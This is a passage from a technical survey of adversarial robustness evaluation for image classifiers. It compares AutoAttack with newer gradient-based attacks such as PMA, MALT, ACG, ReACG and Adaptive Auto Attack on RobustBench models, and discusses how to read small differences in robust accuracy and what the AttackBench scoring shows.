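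To address the possible objection that a smaller bound would solve the problem, Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack tests at a range of bounds on ImageNet and on photographs of faces. They report that other attacks still did better against the detector.

But robust accuracy depends on whether any image within the bound fools the classifier, so an adversarial example counts even if a detector would notice it. AutoAttack also isn't designed to evade detectors, so its failure against one doesn't show that an attacker who knew about the detector would fail too.

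The result is also limited because Lorenz and colleagues tested no adversarially trained models, which are what RobustBench ranks. The smallest change that fools such a model is usually much larger, so DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack may lose some of their advantage. The experiment cannot show whether the ranking of robust models would change with image size.

Their doubts about practical relevance are harder to dismiss. Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good result on the leaderboard doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because attackers don't have to stay within a norm bound. The ImageNet leaderboard partly addresses the objection about image resolution, but most l∞ entries are still for CIFAR images of 32 by 32 pixels.

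AutoAttack can also be too strong for some comparisons. It reduces the accuracy of nearly all ImageNet models without adversarial training to almost zero, so it can hardly rank them. Most of the 326 ImageNet models that Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues compared in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) were of this kind. They measured robustness with two other popular attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but report that a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

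## Single attacks that change the loss or the target class

Since 2020, many papers have proposed a single attack to replace AutoAttack, claiming that it is stronger or faster. A stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than the full ensemble on the same model and images, which proves that AutoAttack's figure was too high. A faster attack reaches about the same figure with less computation, so it adds no new information about the model.

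One group of these attacks keeps PGD-style steps but changes the loss or the target classes. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the loss and reduces the number of target classes. Ma and colleagues designed margin decomposition to deal with imbalanced gradients. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) builds the probability margin attack (PMA) on margin decomposition. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) keeps AutoAttack's loss but chooses the targets differently. Yu and colleagues rescale the logits before computing cross-entropy.

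The next table compares the robust accuracy under each attack with AutoAttack's.

| Attack | Models | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's, in points | Share of AutoAttack's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-margin, 3 targets | 4 | 0.44 to 1.79 higher | 1–3% |
| Minimum-margin, 9 targets | 4 | from 0.07 lower to equal | 18–27% |
| Margin decomposition | 17 | 0.14 to 8.61 higher | – |
| Ensemble with margin decomposition | 17 | from 0.40 lower to 0.09 higher | – |
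| PMA | 29 | from 0.03 lower to 0.37 higher | 3% |
| PMA and targeted APGD | 29 | 0.02 to 0.15 lower | 25% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy (CIFAR-10, l∞) | 15 | 0.05 to 7.29 higher | – |
| MALT | 9 | from 0.07 lower to equal | 19–30% |

The two ensembles and MALT are arguably stronger than AutoAttack, but only by fractions of a point. The others need less compute, but some of them measure robustness much less accurately on particular models.

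### The minimum-margin attack

An untargeted margin attack may never move towards the wrong class that is easiest to reach. Gao and colleagues therefore target one wrong class t at a time and maximise z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus that of the correct class y.

1. Rank the wrong classes by their probability at the unaltered image.
2. Attack the first class for 20 iterations, using APGD's rule for halving the step size.
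3. If the model still classifies the image correctly, attack the next class. Give up after three classes.

AutoAttack's targeted APGD also ranks the classes by logit and stops at the first success. The savings in computation come from running at most 60 iterations instead of 900 and leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the results for two ResNet-18 networks.

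| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-margin, 3 targets, 20 iterations | 46.69% | 126 | 49.15% | 332 |
| Minimum-margin, 5 targets, 20 iterations | 46.34% | 182 | 48.69% | 587 |
| Minimum-margin, 9 targets, 100 iterations | 46.11% | 1,421 | 47.29% | 4,431 |
| Untargeted AutoAttack | 46.43% | 3,885 | 48.44% | 11,146 |
| AutoAttack with targeted DLR and FAB-T | 46.12% | 5,970 | 47.36% | 25,116 |

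The paper's main claim is that the attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. This claim compares the three-target version with an ensemble of untargeted attacks similar to AutoAttack's first version. Compared with the current standard version, shown in the last row, the three-target version takes about 2% of the time on CIFAR-10 but leaves accuracy 0.57 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.79 points higher on SVHN. It is good enough for checking a model after every round of training, but too weak for a final robustness figure.

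The nine-target version is nearly identical to AutoAttack's targeted APGD, but uses the margin loss instead of DLR. It matches the full ensemble in about a quarter of the time. This agrees with Melis and colleagues' finding that FAB-T and Square Attack add almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained models.

Trying only a few targets works because the most probable wrong classes are usually the easiest to reach. On CIFAR-100, trying three targets achieved 99.5% of the success rate of trying all 99, in 3.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes by the model's output on an adversarial example from a 20-step PGD run, instead of on the unaltered image. This reduced the difference between using three and nine targets from 0.42 to 0.11 points on CIFAR-10 and from 0.61 to 0.13 on SVHN. They call this a limited improvement and prefer ranking on the unaltered image, which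 is simpler and needs no extra run.

DLR may not need its denominator. On the CIFAR-10 network, 20-step PGD defeated 5,219 of the 10,000 images with the plain targeted margin and 5,078 with targeted DLR. DLR succeeded on only two images where the plain margin failed. However, this was an ordinary adversarially trained network, and DLR's large advantages came on models that probably mask their gradients. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a targeted margin attack left the bilateral model with 57.5% accuracy and the sensible model with 48.4%, while targeted DLR left them with 38.6% and 35.9%. Those attacks also used different step sizes, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

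### Margin decomposition

Margin decomposition addresses the case where one half of the margin's gradient drowns out the other. The attack begins with one half alone and then switches to the full margin:

- **First stage:** raise the highest wrong logit in even-numbered runs, and lower the correct logit in odd-numbered runs.
- **Second stage:** maximise the margin, starting from wherever the first stage ended.

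Ma and colleagues used 20 steps for the first stage and 80 for the second. Within each stage, the step size follows a cosine curve from 2ε down to almost zero. In a first stage of K′ steps, the size of step k is

η = ε · (1 + cos(π · (k − 1) / K′))

With ε = 8/255, the first step is 16/255 and the eleventh is 8/255. The step size returns to 16/255 at the start of the second stage, so the attack can leave the neighbourhood where the first stage ended. Ma and colleagues describe the first stage as a way to find a good starting point.

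They also propose a measure of the imbalance. It uses only the pixel values where the two halves of the gradient have opposite signs, grouped by whether the wrong or the correct logit's half is larger. Each group's total is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient, and the imbalance ratio is the larger total divided by the smaller. A high ratio is a reason to try margin decomposition, but it doesn't predict how far accuracy will fall. MART, an adversarially trained model, has a higher ratio than the sensible model but is about 11 points more robust under the attack.

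The untargeted version of margin decomposition beat the best of four other untargeted attacks on all 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points, but it never beat AutoAttack. Its largest gains were on the sensible, adversarial interpolation and bilateral models. The adversarial interpolation model kept 45.07% accuracy under margin decomposition and 36.46% under AutoAttack, so starting with one of the margin loss's two terms does not replace trying several target classes.

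The targeted version raises one chosen logit z_t in its first stage and then maximises z_t − z_y. It was stronger than AutoAttack's targeted APGD on 12 of the 17 models, with the largest gap, 1.5 points, on the bilateral model. It was at most 0.05 points weaker on the other five. On seven models it beat the full AutoAttack ensemble, by at most 0.06 points.

Ma and colleagues then built an ensemble from both versions of margin decomposition, APGD with cross-entropy, and FAB. It measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 13 models, the same on two, and higher on two. Their table marks adversarial interpolation as a win for the new ensemble, but lists robust accuracy of 36.55% for it and 36.46% for AutoAttack. The largest reductions were 0.40 points on feature scattering and 0.35 on the sensible model. Because the ensemble has no gradient-free attack, it would probably do worse than AutoAttack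 on a discontinuous defense such as k-winners-take-all.

### The loss behind PMA

PMA keeps the two stages but computes the margin from probabilities instead of logits. With m for the most probable wrong class, the probability margin loss is

PM = p_m − p_y

Like the ordinary margin, it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient follows from the rule ∇p = p · ∇log p:

∇PM = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_m · ∇(log p_m)

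The first gradient on the right is the cross-entropy gradient, which points away from the correct class. The second is the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy attack, which points towards class m. PM weights the two by the class probabilities. If both weights were 1, the sum would be the gradient of the ordinary margin loss, because log p_m − log p_y = z_m − z_y.

For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the probabilities are 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, so PM = 0.117 − 0.862 = −0.745. The table shows how much each logit contributes to the gradient under three losses.

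| Loss | Correct class | Runner-up | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.138 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability margin | −0.220 | 0.204 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Unlike the margin, PM gives the third and fourth classes some influence, so the attack can move towards them. That influence fades as the runner-up's logit approaches the highest logit. In the table, the third class has 6% of the runner-up's weight under PM and 14% under cross-entropy. If the logits change to 3.5, 3.4, 1 and 0, these shares become 0.4% and 9%. An attack using PM can therefore explore several classes at first, then concentrate on one near the decision boundary, where an attack using cross-entropy is still influenced by several.

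Whether this helps depends on how the attack uses targets. Xie and colleagues compared the losses in untargeted PGD and APGD on 29 models and found PM strongest throughout, by an average of 1.22 points on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues had tested the same formula with a fixed target, where it succeeded on 47 fewer images than the plain margin. These results are compatible because an attack with a fixed target doesn't need to explore other classes. An untargeted attack has more to gain from exploring when there are a thousand classes, which would explain the larger effect on ImageNet.

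The gradient of PM, like that of cross-entropy, can vanish on a confident model, a problem the ordinary margin avoids. PMA should therefore fail on models such as that of Atzmon and colleagues. The 29 models are all leading RobustBench entries, so they don't test this.

### PMA on 29 leaderboard models

PMA makes a single run of 100 steps, with 25 in the first stage and the same cosine curve for the step size. As written, the algorithm uses −p_y in the first stage of the first run and would use p_m there only in a second run. Under the l∞ norm, where only the signs of the gradient matter, this makes the first 25 steps identical to an ordinary cross-entropy attack. Switching stages at step 15, 20 or 30 instead made little difference, raising accuracy by at most 0.07 points on six models. Dividing the 100 steps among five runs weakened the attack more, raising accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

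The comparison covered ten CIFAR-10 models, eight CIFAR-100 models and eleven ImageNet models, all under the l∞ norm at the usual bounds. Xie and colleagues write that PMA surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models. In their table, PMA leaves lower accuracy on only two of them, 70.67% against AutoAttack's 70.70% and 67.72% against 67.75%, and ties on the third at 71.10%. Each win is a difference of three images out of 10,000. AutoAttack was ahead on the other 26 models, including all the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Averaged over all 29, accuracy was 0.12 points higher under PMA than under AutoAttack.

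This is an impressive result for 3% of the computation, but the new loss accounts for only part of it. On the CIFAR-10 models, the schedule and the two stages seem to matter more than the loss. Replacing plain PGD with the two-stage procedure while keeping the PM loss lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Replacing the ordinary margin with PM within the two-stage procedure lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.44 points.

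PMA's speed let Xie and colleagues run a test that would take AutoAttack months. They collected a million captioned photographs from the web and attacked the five leading ImageNet models on them. The photographs have no class labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. The share of unchanged predictions was above 59% on ImageNet's test images and below 19% on the new ones, and the ranking of the models also changed. Many of the photographs probably show things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, where the original prediction is little more than a guess and is easy to change. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models are less robust than their ImageNet results imply. On a sample of 10,000 of these photographs, AutoAttack was 0.10 to 0.76 points stronger than PMA.

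### PMA in an ensemble

PMA alone uses less compute than AutoAttack, and adding AutoAttack's targeted APGD also makes it stronger. Together, they gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. Some differences are as small as two images, and a new random start can change an AutoAttack figure by about as much. But random variation alone would favour AutoAttack on some models, so lower accuracy on all 29 is good evidence of a real, if tiny, improvement.

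AutoAttack also contains targeted APGD, so the comparison is between PMA and AutoAttack's other three attacks. On these models, PMA alone contributed more than those three. Among 16 possible partners for PMA on the CIFAR-10 models, targeted APGD was the best, presumably because an attack on fixed classes finds adversarial examples that an untargeted one misses. Replacing targeted APGD's DLR loss with the margin or PM loss made almost no difference.

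To see how much lower measured robust accuracy could go, Xie and colleagues combined PMA with all 16 partners. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower under the 17 attacks than under AutoAttack, and most of the attacks added later found no new adversarial examples. This suggests that AutoAttack's figures for such models are close to the limit of current gradient-based attacks. It doesn't show how close they are to the true robust accuracy, since the 17 attacks are variations on a few ideas and may all miss the same adversarial examples.

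The tenth model mixes the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one, much like MixedNUTS. The added attacks lowered its accuracy from 68.06% under AutoAttack to 67.07%. Most of them lowered it a little, including some near the end of the sequence, so the true value may be well below 67.07%. A mixture may need an attack designed for it, as MixedNUTS did.

### Other losses from 2025

Yu and colleagues' rescaling keeps the cross-entropy gradient from vanishing. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, a single untargeted run of 100 steps with rescaling left 40.12% accuracy, compared with 79.12% for ordinary cross-entropy. PMA could presumably use the same rescaling.

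The attack takes less compute than AutoAttack but is not stronger. It came within 0.4 points of the ensemble on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 models under l∞. On the remaining model, from max-margin adversarial training, it left 47.05% accuracy, compared with 39.76% for AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's results had shown that targeting accounts for most of the attack's success on this model. On five MNIST models, the attack was 0.2 to 3.7 points weaker than the ensemble, probably because it lacks Square Attack, which is usually the strongest of AutoAttack's four components on MNIST. A better loss can replace much of AutoAttack except on unusual models, where the other components are still needed.

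Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, optimise up to eight losses at once. They include cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and four losses that other researchers found by automated search. The attack works on a small set of perturbations δ₁, …, δ_K of the same image and maximises

min over losses i of [ max over perturbations k of Lᵢ(x + δ_k) ]

With the inner maximum, each loss needs only one perturbation that does well on it. The outer minimum focuses the optimisation on the loss where the perturbations do worst. The perturbations can therefore specialise, and there can be fewer of them than losses. The attack replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations and uses APGD for the steps.

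The published objective weights all the losses equally without putting them on a common scale. For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, cross-entropy is 0.149, DLR is −0.5 and the margin is −2. Taking the minimum of these three would select the margin just because its values run lower. Guo and colleagues report that their attack outperforms single-loss attacks, including eight separate attacks with one loss each. This is a weaker claim than outperforming AutoAttack, which also varies the targets and the type of attack.

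*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that an attack called BETA matches AutoAttack on the leading RobustBench models. Most other attacks with new losses also produce the same figures as AutoAttack.

### MALT: choosing the targets by distance

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's nine targets include every wrong class, so choosing targets better could save time but not add any. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and may leave out a class that the attack could have reached.

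MALT estimates how far away each class is. For every wrong class j among the 100 with the highest logits, it computes

distance to j ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

The numerator is the gap the attack has to close, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a small change to the image can close it. For example, a class that trails the correct logit by 2, with a gap that closes at a rate of 10, has an estimated distance of 0.2. A class that trails by 5, with a gap that closes at a rate of 50, has an estimated distance of 0.1, so it is closer despite its lower logit. MALT then runs AutoAttack's targeted APGD, with the DLR loss and 100 iterations, on the nine closest classes.

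FAB uses the same estimate at every iteration to find the nearest boundary, but MALT computes it only once, at the unaltered image. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier under the l2 norm. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT only under l∞, where the matching formula would instead divide by the sum of the absolute gradient entries and might rank the classes better.

For a neural network, the ranking is useful only if the gradients don't change too much between the original image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, trained on data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. It covers only directions perpendicular to that subspace. They also measured the gradients of two leading robust networks within the usual bounds. The gradients changed very little in random directions, and more, but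 gradually, in adversarial directions. The theorem has limited relevance to real image classifiers, so the main evidence for MALT is its experimental results.

| Data set | Models | Reduction in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT also defeated every image that AutoAttack had defeated. It is faster because it makes fewer passes through the network. An image that survives takes 1,900 passes under MALT, including 100 to rank the classes, compared with 9,727 under AutoAttack. The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack's early stages defeat more of the images, which then skip the slower stages.

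The extra successes are few. In two of the ImageNet examples, the classes that worked ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack would never have targeted them. On the one model tested, ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 gave the same accuracy, so 100 was enough for that model.

The CIFAR-100 comparison slightly favours MALT. Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times per model and kept the best result, but took AutoAttack's single figure from RobustBench. To limit the effect of chance, they counted an additional success only if the target class was outside the nine that AutoAttack tries. RobustBench has adopted two of the MALT results. It still lists a third model at 36.88% robust accuracy, although MALT reduced this to 36.81%, the largest improvement among the nine models.

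## Single attacks that change the search direction or the starting point

Some attacks keep the margin or DLR loss but change the search direction or the starting point. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) introduce Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which replaces APGD's step with one from the classical conjugate gradient method. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* introduces ReACG, which corrects a weakness in ACG's search direction. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) learn good starting points from earlier successes on the same model. Of these three attacks, only Adaptive Auto Attack has given lower robust accuracy than the full AutoAttack ensemble.

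### The conjugate direction

APGD follows the sign of the current gradient and adds some momentum. ACG follows the sign of a direction s that mixes the current gradient with the previous direction:

v = ∇L(xₖ₋₁) − ∇L(xₖ)

β = −⟨∇L(xₖ), v⟩ / ⟨sₖ₋₁, v⟩

sₖ = ∇L(xₖ) + β · sₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(sₖ) )

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first direction is the gradient, and β is 0 whenever the formula would divide by zero. ACG has no separate momentum term and uses APGD's step-size schedule.

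The formula for β makes the new direction perpendicular to v, the last change in the gradient. On a quadratic function, a move in this direction leaves the slope along the previous direction unchanged, so the search doesn't undo its earlier progress. With exact step lengths, the classical method solves a convex quadratic problem in n variables in at most n steps. ACG loses this guarantee because it keeps only the signs of s and clips the result, so the evidence for it is experimental.

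Suppose, for example, that an image has two pixel values and that the gradient at the start is (4, 2). The first step, of size 2ε, takes both values to the upper edge of their range, where the gradient is (1, 1). PGD would push both values further up and the projection would return them to the edge, so the image would not change. APGD's momentum points the same way and doesn't help. For ACG, v = (3, 1) and β = −4/14 ≈ −0.29, so s ≈ (−0.14, 0.43). The second value stays at the upper edge and the first moves to the lower edge. The slope for the first value had dropped from 4 to 1, which suggests that the first step had carried it close to a peak or past it.

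β is negative in this example. Textbook versions of the method often replace a negative β with zero, which here would give the PGD step again. Yamamura and colleagues tried this on three CIFAR-10 models, where it affected 30% to 41% of the iterations. On two of them the attack became slightly weaker than APGD. On the third, from max-margin adversarial training, its lead over APGD shrank from 6.1 points to 1.0.

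### Why ACG switches target class

On the CIFAR-10 models, ACG changed the wrong class it was pushing towards at least once for 42.47% of images, compared with 1.36% for APGD. ACG makes longer moves, so it more often reaches points where the highest-scoring wrong class is different.

Switching between classes seems to produce most of ACG's additional successes. On average, ACG succeeded on 0.68% of the images where APGD had not, and for 96% of those it ended on a different class from APGD. When both attacks succeeded, they ended on different classes for only 6% of the images.

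The early part of the search matters most. On the max-margin model, Yamamura and colleagues used the conjugate direction until the step size first fell to ε, then switched to the ordinary gradient. This left robust accuracy at 44.23%, the same as ACG. Starting with the ordinary gradient and switching to the conjugate direction at that point left it at 49.15%, only slightly below APGD's 50.33%.

### ACG on 64 models

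The main test compared ACG with APGD on 64 RobustBench models under the l∞ norm: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet. Both attacks maximised the margin loss in five runs of 100 iterations. ACG left lower robust accuracy on 63 models and was about 0.2 points worse on the other, a CIFAR-100 network. With the DLR loss, it did better on all 64. The median gain with the margin loss was a little under half a point, and apart from the max-margin model no gain exceeded 1.2 points. The two attacks took about the same time. On about three quarters of the models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD.

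But the comparison was with untargeted APGD, and AutoAttack's strongest component is the targeted version. The next table converts the published success rates into robust accuracy and adds the AutoAttack figures that Liu and colleagues list for the same CIFAR-10 defenses.

| Defense | APGD, margin | ACG, margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 60.41% | 59.97% | 59.53% |
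| Adversarial training after pre-training | 56.18% | 55.64% | 54.92% |
| Adversarial training stopped early | 55.08% | 54.31% | 53.42% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 50.33% | 44.23% | 41.51% |

ACG closes between 43% and 69% of the gap between untargeted APGD and the ensemble, using about a tenth of the ensemble's computation on an image that survives every attack. It does best on the max-margin model, where Croce and Hein's results had shown that the choice of target class matters most. Switching classes during the search is therefore a partial substitute for attacking each class in turn. The 64-model test doesn't show whether ACG would add anything to AutoAttack.

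### ReACG

ACG's coefficient β is usually below 10 in absolute value, but its average over 10,000 images reached about 500 at some iterations. When β is this large, the previous direction far outweighs the gradient at the current point, so the new direction is almost parallel to the old one.

ReACG tests for this at every iteration. It divides each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the previous direction and averages the absolute values. If the average is smaller than |β|, it recomputes β from gradients scaled to length 1 and uses the new value if its absolute value is smaller.

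It also changes the checkpoints at which the step size may shrink. An automated search on five CIFAR-10 networks replaced APGD's constants 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints fall at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. The step size therefore stays at 2ε for at least 43 iterations instead of 22, which lengthens the phase that gave ACG its advantage.

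The paper reports that ReACG typically gains 0.4 to 0.9 points over APGD and 0.1 to 0.4 over ACG on 30 RobustBench models, ten for each data set. Results on individual models vary more. With the margin loss, ReACG ranged from 0.90 points worse than APGD to 0.96 points better. It did worse than APGD on three models, all of which combine two networks, and on one of them the difference was a single image. The paper also reports that ReACG beat both older attacks on more than 90% of the models, which is true with the DLR loss (28 of 30) but not with the margin loss (25 of 30).

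ReACG was most consistent on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. There it beat both attacks on all ten models with either loss. ReACG is a better untargeted attack than APGD, but it does not replace the ensemble. Its best result on the adversarially trained Swin-L was a robust accuracy of 60.56%, one point above the 59.56% that RobustBench lists.

### Adaptive Auto Attack: learning where to start

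PGD usually starts from random noise. Output diversified initialization instead chooses a starting point by its effect on the logits. It draws a vector w with one random number between −1 and 1 per class, then takes a few steps that increase the sum of the logits weighted by w, raising the logits of classes with positive entries and lowering those with negative entries.

Liu and colleagues recorded which vectors had led to adversarial examples and found a bias that varied by model. On most models, successful vectors tended to lower the correct logit and raise the logit of the class the model finally chose. On feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the max-margin model, they tended to raise both. This second pattern seems odd, because the attack begins by making the model more confident in the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains it.

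Adaptive Auto Attack uses this bias as follows:

1. In the first run, start every image from a random w and attack it with PGD on the margin loss.
2. Add up the vectors that succeeded, and note for each class whether the total is positive or negative.
3. In later runs, draw the entry for the correct class mostly from the side with the noted sign. Pick one wrong class at random and set its entry to 0.8 or −0.8, again with the noted sign. Draw the other entries at random.
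4. Before each new run, rank the remaining images by their loss and drop those with the lowest.

The first run drops no images. After that, the share of images dropped rises by 10 percentage points per run to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The number of iterations per run also grows, from 25 to 50, so the attack concentrates on the images that seem closest to being misclassified.

Liu and colleagues tested the learned directions by comparing them with their exact opposites and with random directions. They ran each attack five times, with 30 iterations per run.

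| Defense | Opposite directions | Random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 59.81% | 59.80% | 59.63% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |

The starting direction hardly matters on the ordinary adversarially trained model, but a bad start can weaken an attack by many points on the other two, where the gradient near the original image gives a poor search direction.

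### Lower robust accuracy on all 47 models

The full attack measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models, by 0.02 to 0.46 points and about 0.1 on average. The largest improvements, such as 0.39 points on the model of Atzmon and colleagues, were on defenses that had already done badly in the 2020 re-evaluation or had misleading gradients.

For 25 of the 47 models, the AutoAttack figure equals the one the defense's authors reported, so Liu and colleagues probably copied many of the AutoAttack figures from earlier publications. Chance may therefore explain part of a small margin, but it can hardly explain 47 wins out of 47.

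Liu and colleagues report that Adaptive Auto Attack needs about a tenth of AutoAttack's iterations; on average, it made 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. Most of AutoAttack's forward passes come from Square Attack, which adds almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained models. On the model trained with unlabelled data, Adaptive Auto Attack made about 6 million passes in total and AutoAttack made 59 million. Based on the pass counts given earlier, AutoAttack's two APGD attacks alone would take roughly 13 million, about twice as many as Adaptive Auto Attack. On feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible adversarial learning, the saving was much smaller even against full AutoAttack, at about 2.7 times for forward passes and 1.5 times for backward passes.

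### Whether dropping images distorts the result

Adaptive Auto Attack stops attacking the hardest images, but it counts them as robust and keeps them in the total. Stopping early can make the measured robust accuracy too high, if a longer attack would have succeeded, but never too low. A robust accuracy below AutoAttack's is therefore still valid.

Dropping hard-to-attack images can strengthen an attack with a fixed budget, because the saved iterations go to images where the attack is more likely to succeed. Against the feature scattering defense, PGD with a nominal 500 iterations per image reduced accuracy to 52.98% with random starts, 38.08% with learned starts, and 36.72% with both learned starts and dropping.

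Adaptive Auto Attack ranks images by their loss, assuming that those with a low loss are far from being misclassified. Liu and colleagues checked this assumption on five robust models whose loss was informative. On a discontinuous model such as k-winners-take-all, the ranking could be misleading, and the attack might abandon images that were easy to get misclassified. None of the 47 models was discontinuous, and the attack has no gradient-free component to fall back on.

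### How to read a small margin

A difference of 0.05 percentage points is five images out of 10,000, and 0.02 points is one image out of the 5,000 customary for ImageNet. Both attacks are run on the same images, so sampling error isn't the problem. Even a margin of one image shows that AutoAttack's figure was too high, but it doesn't show that the new attack is better in general.

The difference in robust accuracy between two attacks also doesn't show how many images only one of them defeats. Out of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, ACG on average defeated 68 that APGD missed, while APGD defeated 6 that ACG missed. The net margin is 62 images, but running both attacks gives a lower robust accuracy than either alone. Adding attacks to an ensemble can't raise robust accuracy, so a new ensemble may beat an old one by a few images simply because it makes more attempts.

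Repeated runs of a single attack have the same effect. Suppose 20 images are borderline, and each run has an even chance of fooling the model on each one. One run succeeds on about 10 of them, and five runs together succeed on about 19. Comparing the best of five runs with a single AutoAttack run would therefore show a gap of 0.09 points even if the two attacks were equally strong. A fair comparison needs the same number of random starts as well as similar budgets.

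Even the perturbation bound has to match exactly when attacks are compared. Some CIFAR-10 papers use 0.031 and others use 8/255, which is about 0.0314. As the bound increases from 0 to 8/255, Mądry's adversarially trained model loses an average of 5.4 percentage points of accuracy for every 1/255. At that rate, the difference between the two bounds changes accuracy by about half a point, which is more than any of Adaptive Auto Attack's margins over AutoAttack.

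Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame unreliable comparisons on mismatched models and metrics, unchecked reimplementations and unequal budgets. Using different versions of AutoAttack, which changed in August 2020, can also make comparisons unreliable.

### AttackBench

AttackBench removes some of these differences by giving every attack the same models and at most 2,000 passes per image. It scores attacks over a range of bounds. For each image, it records the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. Together, these distances give a curve of robust accuracy against ε for an imaginary best attack. With clean accuracy ρ, the smallest bound ε₀ at which this curve reaches zero, and the area under each curve up to ε₀, the score of an attack on one model is

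score = (ρ · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area for the best attack)

If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.1, and the areas are 0.036 and 0.030, the score is 0.054/0.060, or 90%. An attack that matched the best known result on every image would score 100%, and one that never succeeded within ε₀ would score 0%. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over five CIFAR-10 models and, separately, four ImageNet models.

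APGD works at a fixed bound, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at up to ten bounds per image to find the smallest that worked, within the same total budget. It still came out near the top:

| Data set and norm | Targeted APGD | APGD | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 97.6% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 92.2% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 99.2% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet, l2 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 98.6% |

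FAB is not among the top five attacks under any norm or among the five worst that the paper lists for CIFAR-10, so it ranks somewhere in the middle. This is a poor result for an attack designed to find the smallest change, which is what the score rewards.

The implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under l∞, APGD scored 97.0% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that the library uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. Another library's default of five restarts used up the budget so quickly that APGD's score on CIFAR-10 under the l1 norm fell from 90.9% to about 26%. When a paper reports a half-point gain over APGD, the gain may therefore come only from unfavourable default settings in the APGD implementation it used.

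AttackBench did not test ACG, ReACG or Adaptive Auto Attack, so it does not independently check the claims made about them. It also leaves out gradient-free attacks and does not score AutoAttack as an ensemble.

### Which defenses count as broken

As with PMA and MALT, none of these results changes the conclusion about any defense. The largest drop below AutoAttack's figure, 0.46 points, was on a model with 1.35% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack had already broken. The max-margin model fell from 41.51% to 41.27%, and feature scattering stayed above 36%.

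Replacing AutoAttack's figures with Adaptive Auto Attack's for all 47 models changes the ranking only by swapping two neighbouring CIFAR-10 models, which AutoAttack had separated by two images. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense, have had much larger effects, as on Stable Neural ODE. A researcher who doubts a new defense will therefore usually learn more from one adaptive attack than from another general-purpose search.
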